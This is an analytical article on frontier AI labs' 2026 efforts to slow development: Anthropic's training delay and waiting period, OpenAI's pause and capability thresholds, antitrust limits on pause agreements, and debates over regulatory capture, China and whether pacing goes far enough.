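OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and later said that this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic did not slow down in response. It launched four models between September 1 and October 7, a faster pace than its average for the year. It isn't clear how much Anthropic knew about the pause at the time. OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow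 comparable standards.

### The two essays of November 30

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would extend the delay if security and safety work had not progressed enough by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

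He called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Critics on X suggested that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and then claimed a noble reason for the delay. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and cited protection against theft of the model, so Amodei did not invent the explanation for his essay. But frontier models often run late, and only people who have seen the internal schedule can say whether the model would have been ready in November.

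Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Even the longer waiting period would slow development less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would let them work 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they would do work that takes about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. Over six generations of models, the 14-day rule would delay development by about two weeks and the 90-day rule by about three months. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be about six weeks and nine months,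 and the latter is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The two-week waiting period could matter more for inspection than for slowing development, because it gives evaluators a chance to study a model before it influences its successor.

Amodei's second essay also bears on the trigger claim. He has long argued that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, but in this essay he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He gave no figures for this effect, and he believes the safety benefits outweigh it.

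Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. The proposal built on an essay Pachocki had published on November 22, eight days before Amodei's, so it was not just an answer to Anthropic. Altman and Brockman cited the cost of the September pause as a reason for common standards, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported.

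OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's prediction error, which a scaling formula by Hoffmann and colleagues estimates. By that formula, Chinchilla would have a perplexity of 6.9, and a model trained with ten times the compute about 6.5.

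Differences that small would make thresholds awkward to enforce. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, and they divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which is presumably one reason OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, although that information is commercially sensitive. Rivals could then see its progress between releases. Companies need this kind of information about each other if each will slow down only as long as the others do.

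None of this binds competitors unless Congress acts. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments before large training runs, outside testing that can block a release, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. He opposes any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules. He also supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrict China. Representative Josh Gottheimer had called for mandatory rules in August, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). By early December members of Congress had proposed several ways to regulate frontier developers, but no limit on the speed of development had become law.

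### Whether progress slowed

No public measure shows a slowdown. Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch AI's trend line in November, and METR found that Anthropic had sped up, based on a study that ran until late October, more than six weeks after Amodei's essay.

The pauses were too short to show up in Epoch AI's trend even if they worked perfectly. The trend rises by 14 points a year, so a six-week delay would lower the expected score by about 1.6 points, and OpenAI's two-week pause in Astra's training would lower it by about half a point. Both effects are smaller than the usual scatter of record-setting models around the trend line.

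The effects also take time to appear. If Anthropic starts pre-training in January and needs about six months to finish and test the model, customers won't get it before the summer of 2027. The models released in autumn 2026 reflect decisions made well before the September essay. Anthropic's halt to general releases will be easier to study, because rivals know about it and can respond with models they have already built. If OpenAI and Google also space out their launches over the next few months, that would support the idea that one company's restraint encourages others to slow down. If they keep to their usual pace, as Anthropic did during OpenAI's pauses, that would suggest that each company's schedule depends little on any one rival.

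### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se" and don't consider justifications for them.

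Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a contract under which none of them would train a larger model until an outside tester had approved its safeguards. The companies would consider this a safety measure, but a court might see it as an agreement among competitors to limit output, as if three cement makers had agreed to produce less cement.

A good motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation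 and triple damages. If customers proved that an illegal pause had cost them $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion.

The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others stop work on similar models until someone has found a remedy:

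| Version of the scheme | What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | All promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

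For a pause to work, companies would need a clear commitment, a duty to notify one another, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. Each of these would add legal risk, because a plaintiff could use it to prove that an agreement existed.

Lawyers have proposed several ways round the antitrust problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidelines saying they will judge safety cooperation by the rule of reason. They have already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and some respondents have asked for this. However, federal guidelines would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could create a safe harbour, a legal exemption for agreements that meet set conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how antitrust policy could make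 room for such cooperation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. The firm notes that courts would look more kindly on companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable, but this arrangement would not slow development.

The simplest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem mostly disappears. Felstead considered this the cleanest option but the least likely in the near term.

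Antitrust law helps explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House settled on audits and solo delays, which are the legally safe options. It doesn't explain why the measures were so small, since no antitrust rule prevents Anthropic from waiting 90 days on its own instead of 14.

### Whom a slowdown would help

Opponents of pacing suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. Former fund manager Ed Dowd called the push "House Monopoly" and said that open-source rivals would have to meet standards written by the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out.

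Prices fell sharply in the weeks after the leading companies endorsed pacing. Cartels normally keep prices up, so this is good evidence against an existing cartel, but it doesn't show what an approved agreement would do. A common speed limit would make it harder for a trailing company to overtake the leader, even if nobody intended that. Felstead shares part of this concern. He thinks suspicion of agreements between competitors is well founded, and he wants only a narrow exemption with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

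Other critics focus on Amodei's financial interest. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the public should be wary when someone with so much money at stake in the AI race calls for aggressive regulation. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that accusations of hidden motives come partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if so many insiders meant what they said.

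O'Callahan may well be right about the signatories, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their employers, so the details of the law matter more than anyone's motives. Amodei's proposals on testing and risk assessment apply to frontier developers, which limits the burden on small companies, and he says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Companies trying to capture a regulator usually want the opposite. Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He complains that Amodei spends pages on keeping AI under control but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down.

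### Whether China would take the lead

Trump dismissed the September proposals by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies, and Chinese developers have not paused. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

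By those figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The country could absorb one delay of that size, but not many. If each new model made research 20% faster, the 90-day waiting period would set the country back about three months over six generations, which is also less than the lead. If each model doubled the speed of research, the setback would be about nine months, and the lead could disappear.

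This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep improving at the same pace while the Americans slowed down. But they would slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models or train on their outputs. Amodei's main answer is that the United States can hold China back by restricting chip exports while it takes precautions at home. He also wants talks with Beijing, and praised the White House for agreeing with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei admits, so the United States has room to be more careful.

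The fear of China resembles the trigger claim, with countries in place of companies, and has the same weakness. A Chinese release might make American companies speed up, but they might have gone just as fast without it. Either way, the fear gives opponents of a speed limit a strong argument, and Amodei accepts enough of that argument to rule out a unilateral pause.

### Whether pacing is enough

Critics on the other side think pacing slows development very little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he had been too generous and should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

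The arithmetic supports him, at least on the 14-day wait. The training delay is a larger concession, but it is a single delay of six weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a related argument from the opposite political position. He said that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he really believes frontier AI could end humanity.

Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology could bring enormous benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he is confident of either point. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the first reason, so Amodei's answer would show how much the other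 two matter to him.

Fist and Khan, two policy researchers, take a middle position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They accept that slowing AI has drawbacks, including delayed medicines, and they aren't sure that automated AI research will prove as dangerous as the companies fear. They recommend preparing now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, so that governments could slow development later if they had to. The July signatories asked for much the same thing.
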